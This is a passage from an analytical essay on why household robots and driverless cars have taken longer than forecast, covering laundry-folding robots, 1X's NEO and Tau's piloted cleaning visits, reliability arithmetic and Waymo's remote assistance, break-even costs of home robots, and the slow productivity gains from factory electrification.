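| 1999, repeated in 2008 | Moravec | Person-sized robots do simple chores by 2010 | Did not happen |
| 2003 | Moravec | Robots do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2020 | Did not happen |
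| By 2007 | South Korean ministry | A robot in every home by 2013 | Did not happen |
| By 2007 | Japan's robot association | Industry worth over $50 billion a year by 2025 | Probably far short |
| 2007 | Gates | Robotic devices nearly ubiquitous, no date | Impossible to check |

Every dated forecast in the table was too optimistic, as was the one Jones made to his friends in the 1980s. But writers enjoy quoting failed forecasts, so this short list cannot show how often roboticists get the date wrong.

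Newer forecasts are often too vague to be proved wrong. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (闫, 2026) quotes Huang Quanzhou, who runs operations at a humanoid robot centre in Hubei, China. He expects humanoids to be "more common" in expensive housing and care homes within one to three years, and to enter ordinary homes increasingly "over the next five years and beyond". A few hundred robots would arguably be enough to make the first part true. The same article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that is specific enough to check, of more than a billion humanoids in operation by 2050, including 77.7 million in the United States.

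### Folding the laundry

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a robot to fold towels. They used a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels made by the Californian laboratory Willow Garage. The robot picked up a crumpled towel, turned it in front of its cameras to find the corners, and folded it on a table. In the main test it successfully folded all 50 towels, taking about 25 minutes for each.

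The Laundroid, a wardrobe that folded clothes, was faster but still took five to ten minutes to fold a T-shirt. It cost about $16,000, and its maker went bankrupt in 2019.

The Israeli company FoldiMate built a folding machine about the size of a washing machine, but left the hardest step to the owner, who had to clip each garment to the front before rollers and arms inside folded it. That meant pulling each shirt out of the heap and finding its shoulders, which is what took the PR2 so long. The company said in 2019 that a person could get through about 25 items in five minutes this way. It closed in 2021 without selling any machines to the public.

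Since then, developers have mostly switched from writing out the steps of a fold to training a *policy*, a program that turns camera images directly into arm movements. They train it on many recorded examples, which people usually produce by operating the robot.

A video of a robot folding clothes may show the robot acting on its training or being controlled by the person who is meant to train it. In early 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, folding laundry. Fortune (2024) reports that viewers noticed someone at the edge of the frame controlling it. Musk acknowledged that Optimus could not yet fold laundry by itself.

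In August 2025 the American company Figure released a video of its humanoid folding towels, controlled by a policy. That November, a robot from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence folded unfamiliar clothes for more than two hours without interruption in a home where it had not trained. The robot's policy had improved through practice and human corrections as well as recorded examples. This training more than doubled successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the company's hardest tasks.

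| Machine | Task | Speed | Success | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR2, 2010 | Single crumpled towels | About 25 minutes each | 50 out of 50 | Laboratory |
| Laundroid, 2018 | Mixed clothes | 5–10 minutes per T-shirt | Unknown | Product on sale |
| FoldiMate, 2019 | Clothes that a person clips on | About 25 in five minutes | Unknown | Prototype |
| Optimus, 2024 | Laundry | Unknown | A person controlled it | Company video |
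| Figure's humanoid, 2025 | Towels | Unknown | Unknown | Company video |
| Physical Intelligence's robot, 2025 | Varied, unfamiliar clothes | Over two hours of continuous folding | Failures roughly halved on some hard tasks | Unfamiliar home |

The oldest and slowest robot got the only perfect score, and it had the easiest job. Since 2010 robots have become much faster and can handle a wider range of clothes, but the table does not show whether they have become more reliable. Even the two hours of uninterrupted folding were a company's test, which does not show how well a robot would handle one family's washing for a year.

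### NEO: orders and deliveries

The best-known general-purpose home robot is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid from 1X, a company that started in Norway and now manufactures in California. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment, according to Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025). 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025, and its April 2026 update, *NEO Factory*, reports bookings for 10,000 robots in five days.

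A booking is a much smaller commitment than a purchase. The Robot Report puts the deposit at $200. If all 10,000 bookings included that deposit, customers had paid $2 million towards robots with a combined price of $200 million. The bookings are strong evidence of curiosity, but they do not show how many people will pay the remaining 99 percent of the price.

1X says its factories can make up to 10,000 NEOs a year, and The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* mentions a separate deal to supply up to 10,000 to companies between 2026 and 2030. None of these figures is a count of robots in homes.

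Actual production was much lower. By April the Californian factory had made 17,000 motors. NEO's new hands have 22 joints each, and 1X describes each joint as having its own motor. Two hands would use 44 motors, so 17,000 would be enough for fewer than 400 robots, even if the arms and legs needed none.

The first of those robots went to 1X's own staff for testing at home. The company told customers that some would get a NEO in 2026 and others later. eWeek described deliveries as "still ahead" in *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year*, and Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Few if any paying customers can have had one for long by then. Sifted reports that buyers outside the United States must wait until at least 2027.

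1X promises only simple tasks from NEO on the first day. The Robot Report lists opening the door to guests, fetching things and turning off the lights at night. For a chore that NEO cannot do yet, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide the robot remotely, and the robot is supposed to learn from the session. A buyer who wants the laundry folded may therefore depend on a remote employee for some time.

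Koetsier describes a video in which a NEO head, a factory reject sitting on some books, finds and plays a film on a television when somebody asks. The task requires no hands, and a cheap smart speaker can do something similar.

### Other robots on offer

Figure's deliveries are harder to assess. eWeek reports that the company doubled its production and deliveries three months in a row. That eightfold increase could be from five robots to 40 or from 500 to 4,000, and it does not show how many went to homes rather than factories.

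A San Francisco start-up sells the Nori A3 for $1,688, less than a tenth of the price of NEO. In *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, Ghoshal (2026) reports that the robot learns tasks from its users and that the company planned a second batch of 100 for the autumn. Because users teach it tasks, the robot may suit hobbyists better than people who want less housework.

In China, Hubei Giga World Robot announced that it would lend 100 humanoids to households free of charge from the third quarter of 2026. Its promotional video shows the robot, SeeLight S1, cooking eggs, cleaning a toilet, hanging out washing and folding it when dry. The company says the robot does all this independently. By June, more than 2,000 people had asked to take part, including a couple aged 75 who struggled to cook and clean. Their requests are evidence of demand for such a robot, but because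 the trial is free, they don't indicate how many people would buy one.

| Robot | Price | Orders or interest | Reported use in homes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | $20,000 or $499 a month | 10,000 bookings | Tests by employees | Robot, with remote help for unfamiliar chores |
| Nori A3 | $1,688 | Unknown | Unknown | Robot, after users teach it |
| SeeLight S1 | Free trial | Over 2,000 messages | 100 homes planned | Robot, according to its maker |

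Worldwide totals for humanoid robots are poor evidence of how many do housework. eWeek reports that about 13,000 were shipped in 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a higher estimate of 20,000 installed, from Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot. But Zhou thinks that only a few thousand are actually working and that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment.

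Even in warehouses, which are tidier than homes, far more humanoid robots have been ordered than are in use. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouse work, has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots from a single related party, due to ship in 2027. In the first half of 2026 it sold no robots and took in $174,362.

### A visit from the cleaners

The most detailed independent reports come from customers of Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company that offers cleaning visits instead of selling its humanoids. In August 2026 CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported that Tau charged $30 an hour and had opened a pilot to 1,000 households in July. Each robot cost about $50,000 to make. By early November Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings.

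One customer was a reporter from MIT Technology Review, who did not at first mention being a journalist when booking. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises what happened. On the first visit the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. A co-founder, Cornelia Weinzierl, blamed heat, which had shut down the remote controller's equipment, and Tau waived the charge. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

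People at Tau's headquarters were piloting the robots. Weinzierl says the robots can already vacuum and mop without help, the chores most like a Roomba's. When they make a bed or fold laundry, they copy a pilot's movements. A member of Tau's team told MarketWatch that many customers just want help with their underwear, which suggests that folding is popular.

Before the robots came, MarketWatch's reporter, Christine Ji, put away her post and taped paper over photographs of herself, because Tau keeps the video indefinitely to train future robots unless a customer asks it to delete the data. She also kept the robots out of her bedroom and bathroom. Tau's prices are low partly because the company wants the video, so they are a poor guide to what robot cleaning would cost as an ordinary business.

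Two reporters' experiences are a small sample, and neither reporter used a robot regularly for months. But they tried the machines in their own homes, so their accounts are better evidence than company videos.

### Can humanoids learn to use their hands?

In September 2025 Brooks argued that current methods will not make these robots dexterous. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* criticizes plans by companies, including Tesla and Figure, to train humanoids largely on video of people doing things, because video does not record what their hands feel.

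Brooks thinks that touch is essential to dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch. He describes an experiment from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, in which a person struck a match in about seven seconds. With numb fingertips, the same person fumbled and took about four times as long, although they could still see the match.

Brooks argues that large neural networks won't learn dexterity from more video in the way they learned speech, images and language, because engineers in those fields already had good ways to capture and prepare the data. They have no comparable tradition for touch, so more video would only add to the wrong kind of data. He expects the successful "humanoids" of fifteen years from now to have wheels and a variety of hands unlike ours. Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial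 interest in this conclusion, though the developers he criticises have at least as large an interest in the opposite one.

1X is relying on both video and touch. In January 1X (2026) announced a model that learns from internet video and a smaller amount of robot data, and said it lets NEO do tasks with objects and in places it has never encountered. The company has also given NEO new hands with touch sensors and control over how hard they grip. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, thinks that a robot with impressive hands still needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores. By adding the sensors, 1X concedes part of Brooks's argument, but it also makes his criticism of video-only training less relevant to NEO.

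Tau's pilots make beds and fold laundry through simple claws, presumably relying mostly on the cameras. If so, some housework needs much less touch than striking a match does. The same chores might be harder for a policy, though, because the pilots have handled sheets all their lives and can guess how one will feel.

Robots have improved since Brooks wrote, but mostly at tasks that are weak tests of his argument. Physical Intelligence's robot did well at folding clothes, which a clumsy grip does not damage. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, connected a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, to GPT Astra, a general AI model from OpenAI. The model chooses among ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, records where it has seen objects, and changes its plan when an action fails. In a kitchen it had never seen, and with no extra training for that room,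 the robot gathered bags of coffee, threw away old cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view.

That is progress towards a robot that can work out what to do from a vague request. Planning now looks like less of an obstacle than it did to Moravec, but picking up a carton takes little dexterity. A harder test for a robot trained only on video would be a job where sight helps little, such as doing up a small button or finding a key at the bottom of a bag.

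## Why a demonstration says little about reliability

In 2010 the PR2 research robot folded 50 towels out of 50, but a robot that failed to fold one towel in 17 would still have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. As a rough rule, after n successes and no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. For the towels that is 6 percent, so a household that washed ten towels a week might see a failure every fortnight.

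The PR2's test was unusually thorough. Most public demonstrations show a machine doing a job a few times, under conditions its makers chose.

### What the audience does not see

In the summer of 1987, a five-ton van drove itself along more than 20 kilometres of German motorway, reaching its top speed of 96 kilometres an hour. Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues at the armed forces' university in Munich had fitted it with cameras and computers. According to Dickmanns's own history of the project, Dyna-Vision's *Time line “Road vehicles with the sense of vision”*, the stretch was clear, so the van had to stay in its lane but did not have to deal with other drivers.

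Video gives companies more control, because they can keep filming until the robot gets the job right. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes.

Supervision can hide failures even when nobody means to deceive. Unlike an ordinary home, a demonstration may have an engineer with a hand near the stop button who catches mistakes before they do damage. The audience may notice only a brief pause.

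Even an honest demonstration will usually miss rare events. Suppose a car meets something it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles. The chance of that happening on a drive as long as Dickmanns's would be about one in 800. Some events are also too strange for anyone to stage. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Arizona who opened the door of a driverless taxi at 35 miles an hour and got out while it was still moving. The car braked hard but ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

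### Counting failures

The *success rate per task* is the share of attempts that a machine completes properly without help. *Failures per unit of use* are the failures an owner meets in a day, a month or a thousand miles. For a household robot:

failures per day = tasks per day × (1 − success rate)

A robot that does 40 tasks a day and succeeds at 99 percent of them fails 0.4 times a day on average, or 2.8 times a week. Multiplying the number of failures per day by the loss from each one, in money, time or harm, gives the daily loss from unreliability.

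| Success rate | Failures at 40 tasks a day | Chance of completing 20 steps at this rate | Successes in a row needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.8 a week | 82% | About 300 |
| 99.9% | One in 25 days | 98% | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | One in 250 days | 99.8% | About 30,000 |

To show that a robot is 99.99 percent reliable under the 3/n rule, its maker would have to run it at 40 tasks a day for about two years without a failure.

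Most chores involve a series of steps, so a success rate that looks excellent for one step can be poor for the whole chore. A machine that completes each step 99 percent of the time would complete a 20-step chore only about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). To complete the whole chore 99 percent of the time, it could fail at each step only about once in 2,000 tries.

The cost per failure can matter more than the number of failures. Suppose a robot does 40 tasks a day with a 99 percent success rate and leaves a sock on the floor whenever it fails. If the owner would pay 50 cents to avoid picking up the sock, the failures cost 20 cents a day on average. A robot that does the same number of tasks with a 99.99 percent success rate fails a hundredth as often, but if each failure floods the kitchen and causes $5,000 of damage, its failures cost an average of $20 a day.

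### Failures that come together

The 82 percent figure assumes that failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. Real failures often share a cause. If a robot struggles only in dim light, its mistakes will cluster on dark evenings. If every step fails on the one evening in a hundred that is too dark, and no step fails on the others, the robot still completes 99 percent of its chores. An early mistake can also cause later ones. If a robot picks up a shirt by the wrong part, every fold after that may fail, even though the robot folds well from a good start.

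Recovering from errors can change the result even more. Suppose the robot detects every failed step and retries it once, with the same 99 percent chance of success. A step then fails for good once in 10,000 times, and the 20-step chore succeeds 99.8 percent of the time. If the robot detects only nine failures in ten, the chore's success rate drops to about 98 percent, and nearly all the remaining failures are ones it missed. A retry cannot mend a broken glass, and it may fail again if the original cause is still there.

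When many machines rely on the same backup, a single event can overwhelm it. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's regulator that by about 5 pm these requests had risen far above normal and answers were slow, so some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

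Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them because of dark signals. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. A remote worker can easily help one stuck car, but hundreds needed the same help on the same evening.

### Three decades of driverless demonstrations

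Driverless cars are the best evidence of how long reliability takes, because people first demonstrated them almost forty years ago and now use them every day.

Demonstrations became impressive quickly. In 1994 two cars from the Munich university and Daimler-Benz carried guests through ordinary traffic on motorways near Paris at up to 130 kilometres an hour. The cars changed lanes by themselves once a safety driver had agreed. The next year one of them drove itself for about 95 percent of a trip from Munich to Odense in Denmark.

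In July 1995 Navlab 5, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University, crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego. It steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98 percent, while the two researchers on board worked the throttle and brake (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2015). The German car's 95 percent included control of its speed, so it was arguably the more impressive result.

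The American trip was also much too short to test safety. Waymo's safety comparison implies that human drivers in its cities have a crash that injures someone about once every 260,000 miles. A car with ten times that crash rate would still have had about a 90 percent chance of crossing the country without injuring anyone.

Dean Pomerleau, one of the two researchers, recalled in 2015 that they had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. Those 20 years had passed, and he now thought commercially available vehicles were probably another five or ten years away. The revised forecast was about right for taxis in a few cities.

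In 2007 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles on mock city streets closed to ordinary traffic. Brooks credits the contest with making people think such cars might be practical. In 2012 he rode in one of Google's driverless cars, a forerunner of Waymo's, onto a California freeway and safely back to the office.

### Reliability, permits and fleet growth

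Improving reliability seems to have taken up most of the wait after that ride. techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, a mirrored news story, reports that Waymo's first commercial taxi service went live "sort of" at the end of 2018. Waymo did not report its first million miles with nobody in the driver's seat until February 2023. Those miles included two collisions of the kind people would normally report to the police, according to Waymo (2023).

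Permits took less time, at least in California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* lists an application from Waymo's rival Cruise in November 2021 and a final resolution seven months later. Waymo applied in December 2022, ten years after Brooks's ride.

| Period | Length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's drive (1987) to Brooks's ride (2012) | 25 years | Research and demonstrations |
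| Brooks's ride to a limited taxi service (end of 2018) | 6 years | Reliability |
| Taxi service to the first million driverless miles (early 2023) | 4 years | Reliability, with permits |
| First million miles to October 2026 | Under 4 years | Fleet growth, with further permits |

These boundaries are blurry. A company also needs approval from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and may delay applying until it expects to get it, so some of the years in the table's reliability rows may reflect regulators' requirements. And Waymo was still improving its software while the fleet grew.

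Waymo's growth since 2023 has been fast but uneven. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that the company went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and calculated that at that rate it could reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026 it was providing a little over 400,000.

By October 2026, Waymo operated in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It had about 4,000 cars and aimed to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The figure of 4,000 that Brooks gives for cars licensed in San Francisco alone appears to be the size of the whole fleet. That fleet amounts to about one car for every 65,000 household vehicles in the United States.

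Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) predicted that widespread driverless service would take at least a decade and arrive region by region. Six years later, both predictions look sound.

California publishes the most detailed figures. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Earlier that year, the company had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Dickmanns's 1987 drive took place on a clear motorway, and 39 years later freeway traffic was still hard enough to interrupt Waymo's service.

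By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death. That means about 185 injury crashes instead of more than 1,000.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes its data and methods, and earlier versions of the analysis have passed peer review. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. So the result does not show how they would do on a farm track or an unmapped mountain road.

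### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, had what he calls a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the product was very close. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes the wait that followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, 99 percent is two nines, and 99.9 percent is three. He says each nine takes the same amount of work. If he is right, a team whose demonstration works 90 percent of the time has done only a fifth of the work for a product that must work 99.999 percent of the time.

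Karpathy estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. He gives no data for this and says he is unsure of the number.

Waymo's figures allow a rough check. For years California has required companies to report *disengagements*, when a test car's automated system hands over to a person or a person takes over. Waymo reported one every 11,017 miles in 2018. In 2020 it reported 21 in more than 600,000 miles, or about one every 29,000 miles. That is a 2.6-fold improvement in two years. At that pace, a tenfold improvement, or one more nine, would take nearly five years.

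The disengagement figures are weak evidence, though. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly had to intervene around 30 times a day. The operator and the company were probably counting different things, which makes the official figure harder to interpret.

More recent data show that the number of nines depends on what counts as a failure. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California stopped and got remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, so more than 99.5 percent of miles had no such stop, which is two nines. Counting even minor contact, the cars had six collisions per million miles, which is five nines.

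Collisions per mile fell by about 40 percent from the previous quarter, while the rate of remote help did not change. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but the difference is hard to reconcile with a single progression in which each additional nine of reliability (from 99 to 99.9 percent, for example) takes equal work.

Later nines of reliability should also take more miles and money to reach, because the remaining failures are rarer. Engineers need about 100,000 miles of driving to see ten failures that happen once every 10,000 miles, and ten million miles if the failures happen once every million. Simulation can replace some of this driving, and a growing fleet completes the rest sooner. Waymo took until early 2023 to complete its first million driverless miles, but by February 2026 its cars were driving four million a week. Each nine might therefore take a similar number of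 years even if it requires far more miles and money.

Karpathy's rule is a useful warning that most of the work may remain after a system improves from 90 to 99 percent reliability. No public data measure how much effort each additional nine takes, so the rule is not a reliable way to calculate a launch date. Karpathy also limits it to jobs where failure has serious consequences. The first Roomba needed few nines because missing a patch of floor did no harm.

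### Launching with remote help

Remote operation is much older than autonomous driving. In 1925 an inventor sent a driverless sedan down Broadway in New York while operators controlled it by radio from close behind. According to Roos (2026), the controls malfunctioned during the trip.

Waymo's remote workers advise its cars rather than drive them. When a car's software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a question to a worker, whose advice it can accept or reject. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some staff can move a stopped car forward at two miles an hour, but Waymo told Congress that they had done so only in training. Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars directly, at up to ten miles an hour.

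This kind of help lets a company launch a product before it is fully autonomous. The machine can sometimes fail, as long as it detects that it is stuck, waits somewhere safe and calls for help rarely enough for the staff to keep up.

A household robot that does 40 tasks a day and succeeds at 90 percent of them fails four times a day. If it detects every failure and a remote worker takes five minutes to fix each one, it needs 20 minutes of help a day. One worker on an eight-hour shift could in principle look after 24 such robots, but in practice the number would be lower, because many households cook dinner at about the same time and their robots would tend to need help at once. The robot would still be far from autonomous, but its owner might find it useful.

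Remote help can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless vehicle companies, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one followed it.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote workers step in. California's figures now provide part of this information for Waymo. Its remote staff helped stopped cars in the state 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides.

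### Counting the people left

Karpathy suspects that driverless cars still rely on a person out of sight: "we haven't actually removed the person, we've moved them". He adds that he does not know the details of Waymo's system, and his claim seems overstated, since Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

That ratio understates the size of the staff, because the service runs all day, every day. Keeping one seat filled for the 168 hours in a week takes at least four full-time workers. Seventy seats therefore need nearly 300 people, about one for every ten cars.

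Staff hours per ride are a better measure. Keeping seventy remote assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, human drivers would need about 200,000 hours to cover the four million miles driven on those rides. Remote assistance would then take about 6 percent as much labour as driving.

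But driverless taxis also need people to clean and repair the cars, rescue stranded ones and answer passengers' questions. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes first-time riders in Guangzhou who pressed the customer service button to ask where to put their luggage. Even with a better driving system, someone would still have to answer such questions.

Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, tried to count all the frontline jobs, using observations, company documents and interviews with 27 experts. Salvador (2026) reports in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* that their models suggest replacing ordinary taxis with driverless ones would cut these jobs by 57 to 76 percent. The 24 to 43 percent that would remain is several times the share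 implied by remote assistance alone, presumably because most of the remaining work is cleaning, maintenance and support. The estimate depends heavily on how many cars each worker can look after.

The same count works for any machine. It is the total hours that everyone spends on the machine, including people the customer never meets, such as the kitchen staff behind an Automat's windows, divided by the number of jobs it completes. The result can be compared with the time a person would need to do the job directly. When one of Tau's pilots spends an hour guiding a robot through an hour of cleaning, the service uses at least an hour of labour. If a person could have cleaned the same rooms in half an hour, using the robot has at least doubled the labour.

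## Price, existing alternatives and the changes a technology needs around it

A machine can reliably do a chore, such as folding shirts, and still cost more than the chore is worth. The buyer can also do the work by hand, pay somebody else to do it or leave it undone.

### How many hours a robot has to save

A simple break-even rule, ignoring interest, is:

hours to save each year = (price ÷ lifetime in years + yearly upkeep) ÷ value of an hour

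Suppose a robot costs $20,000, as NEO does, lasts five years and needs $500 of upkeep a year. It then costs an average of $4,500 a year. If the owner values an hour of housework at $20, the robot has to save 225 hours a year, or about 4.3 a week, to break even. A household that saved ten hours a week would get its money back in about two years.

| Change to the example | Cost per year | Hours to save per year | Hours per week |
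|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,500 | 225 | 4.3 |
| Price is $10,000 | $2,500 | 125 | 2.4 |
| Price is $40,000 | $8,500 | 425 | 8.2 |
| Robot lasts two years | $10,500 | 525 | 10.1 |
| Robot lasts ten years | $2,500 | 125 | 2.4 |
| An hour is worth $10 | $4,500 | 450 | 8.7 |
| An hour is worth $40 | $4,500 | 113 | 2.2 |

The five-year lifetime is a guess, and a robot that wore out after two years would have to save more than twice as much time each week. Interest matters less, since borrowing the $20,000 at 5 percent over five years would raise the weekly figure from 4.3 hours to about 4.9.

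The time spent on work the robot creates has to be subtracted from the hours it saves. If it does six hours of chores a week but its owner spends two hours clearing floors and rescuing it, it saves four hours and falls just short. The value of an hour is also hard to measure, because people aren't paid to do their own laundry. The price of a cleaner gives an upper limit for most households, since anyone who valued the time more highly could already hire one.

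The first Roomba could justify its price much more easily. It sold for $199, so if it lasted two years and needed no upkeep, it cost about $100 a year. Even with time valued at only $10 an hour, it would cover that cost by saving just under 12 minutes a week. Buyers do not necessarily make this calculation, though, and iRobot's focus group judged the robot largely by how much it resembled an ordinary vacuum.

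### Which vision tasks were worth automating

Economists often measure how "exposed" a job is to AI, meaning how much of it AI could do. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, argues that such measures ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine how fast employers adopt AI.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, added an economic analysis for computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. They searched an American database of occupations for tasks that consist largely of looking at something, such as checking products for damage, and found 420. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be. They estimated the five-year cost of an equally accurate system and compared it with the pay of the workers doing the task in firms of different sizes.

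The paper's example of a small bakery explains most of the result. Five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their time checking food quality, which costs the bakery roughly $14,000 a year. A custom vision system would cost $1.765 million to develop and $242,840 a year to maintain. At those prices, a bakery would need more than 200 bakers before five years of savings covered the engineering costs, even if data and computing were free.

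In American businesses outside farming, 36 percent of jobs included at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8 percent included one that the employer would save money by automating. Measured by pay, 23 percent of the vision work was worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

The $1.765 million comes from a single case study of a project that did not involve images, so it is a weak basis for estimates covering hundreds of tasks. Svanberg and colleagues therefore tried other assumptions. Changing one cost at a time, including cutting engineering costs to a fifth, never raised the share of work worth automating above 33 percent. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share reached 49 percent. It depended much more on how many firms used each system. If one system did a given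 task for the whole economy, 88 percent of the work was worth automating.

They also simulated falling costs. If the whole cost of a system fell by half each year, half of the work would be worth automating by 2026. If it fell by only 10 percent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

Some AI costs have fallen faster than that. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price of running AI models of a given quality falls by about 70 percent a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 80 to 90 percent a year, although the newest models have become more expensive to run.

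Lower running costs would hardly help the bakery. At the computing prices in the 2024 model, running its system would cost about $240 a year, roughly a thousandth of the maintenance bill. The bigger saving would come from a general model that could spot mouldy flour without custom engineering, because its developer could spread the cost over many customers. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would entirely replace custom ones, citing a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs. Those parts would probably be missing from a general model's training data.

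*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, allows a firm to automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. It finds that 10.8 percent of the vision work is worth automating, usually only partly, when each firm builds its own system, and 96.7 percent when firms in the same industry group share one. The newer model works differently and still uses the older study's estimates for data, computing and engineers, so the drop from 23 to 10.8 percent does not mean that automation became less attractive after 2024.

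### Electric motors in factories

A machine's price also excludes *complementary investment*, whatever else people must build, buy, learn or reorganise before the machine pays for itself. This investment may be as small as the tokens that let the Automat stop pricing in nickels, or as large as a new factory.

In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had spread through American business without an obvious rise in productivity. The economic historian Paul David (1990) argued in *The Dynamo & the Computer* that electricity had gone through a similar delay a century earlier.

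Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the factories that electricity had to change. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Electric motors replaced this system in stages:

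1. *One large motor.* Factories first used electric motors in 1883, often to turn the same shafts as before. At a Connecticut textile mill in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The layout stayed the same, and in large plants steam was often still cheaper.
2. *Group drive.* Managers divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. A group could now stop without stopping the others.
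3. *Unit drive.* Each machine got its own motor, so the shafts could go.
4. *New buildings.* Without heavy shafts to support, a factory could have lighter walls and a single storey. Managers could put machines in the order of the work, which reduced the carrying of materials back and forth.

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories by 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts the share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Electricity was supplying half of factory power about 36 years after the first factory motor, though these figures measure the share of horsepower, not the share of factories using electricity.

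The gains in productivity came later still. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 the difference was more than 5 percent a year. Motors already supplied half of the power when this surge began, so buying motors cannot have been enough. David and Wright attribute much of the surge to unit drive and the new factory layouts, which spread in the 1920s. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, as one would expect from a change that affected nearly every kind of factory.

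### How far the comparison holds

Sceptics have argued that electrification and computerisation had little in common, and David wrote a later paper to rebut them. But some of the best reasons for caution about the comparison come from his own work with Wright.

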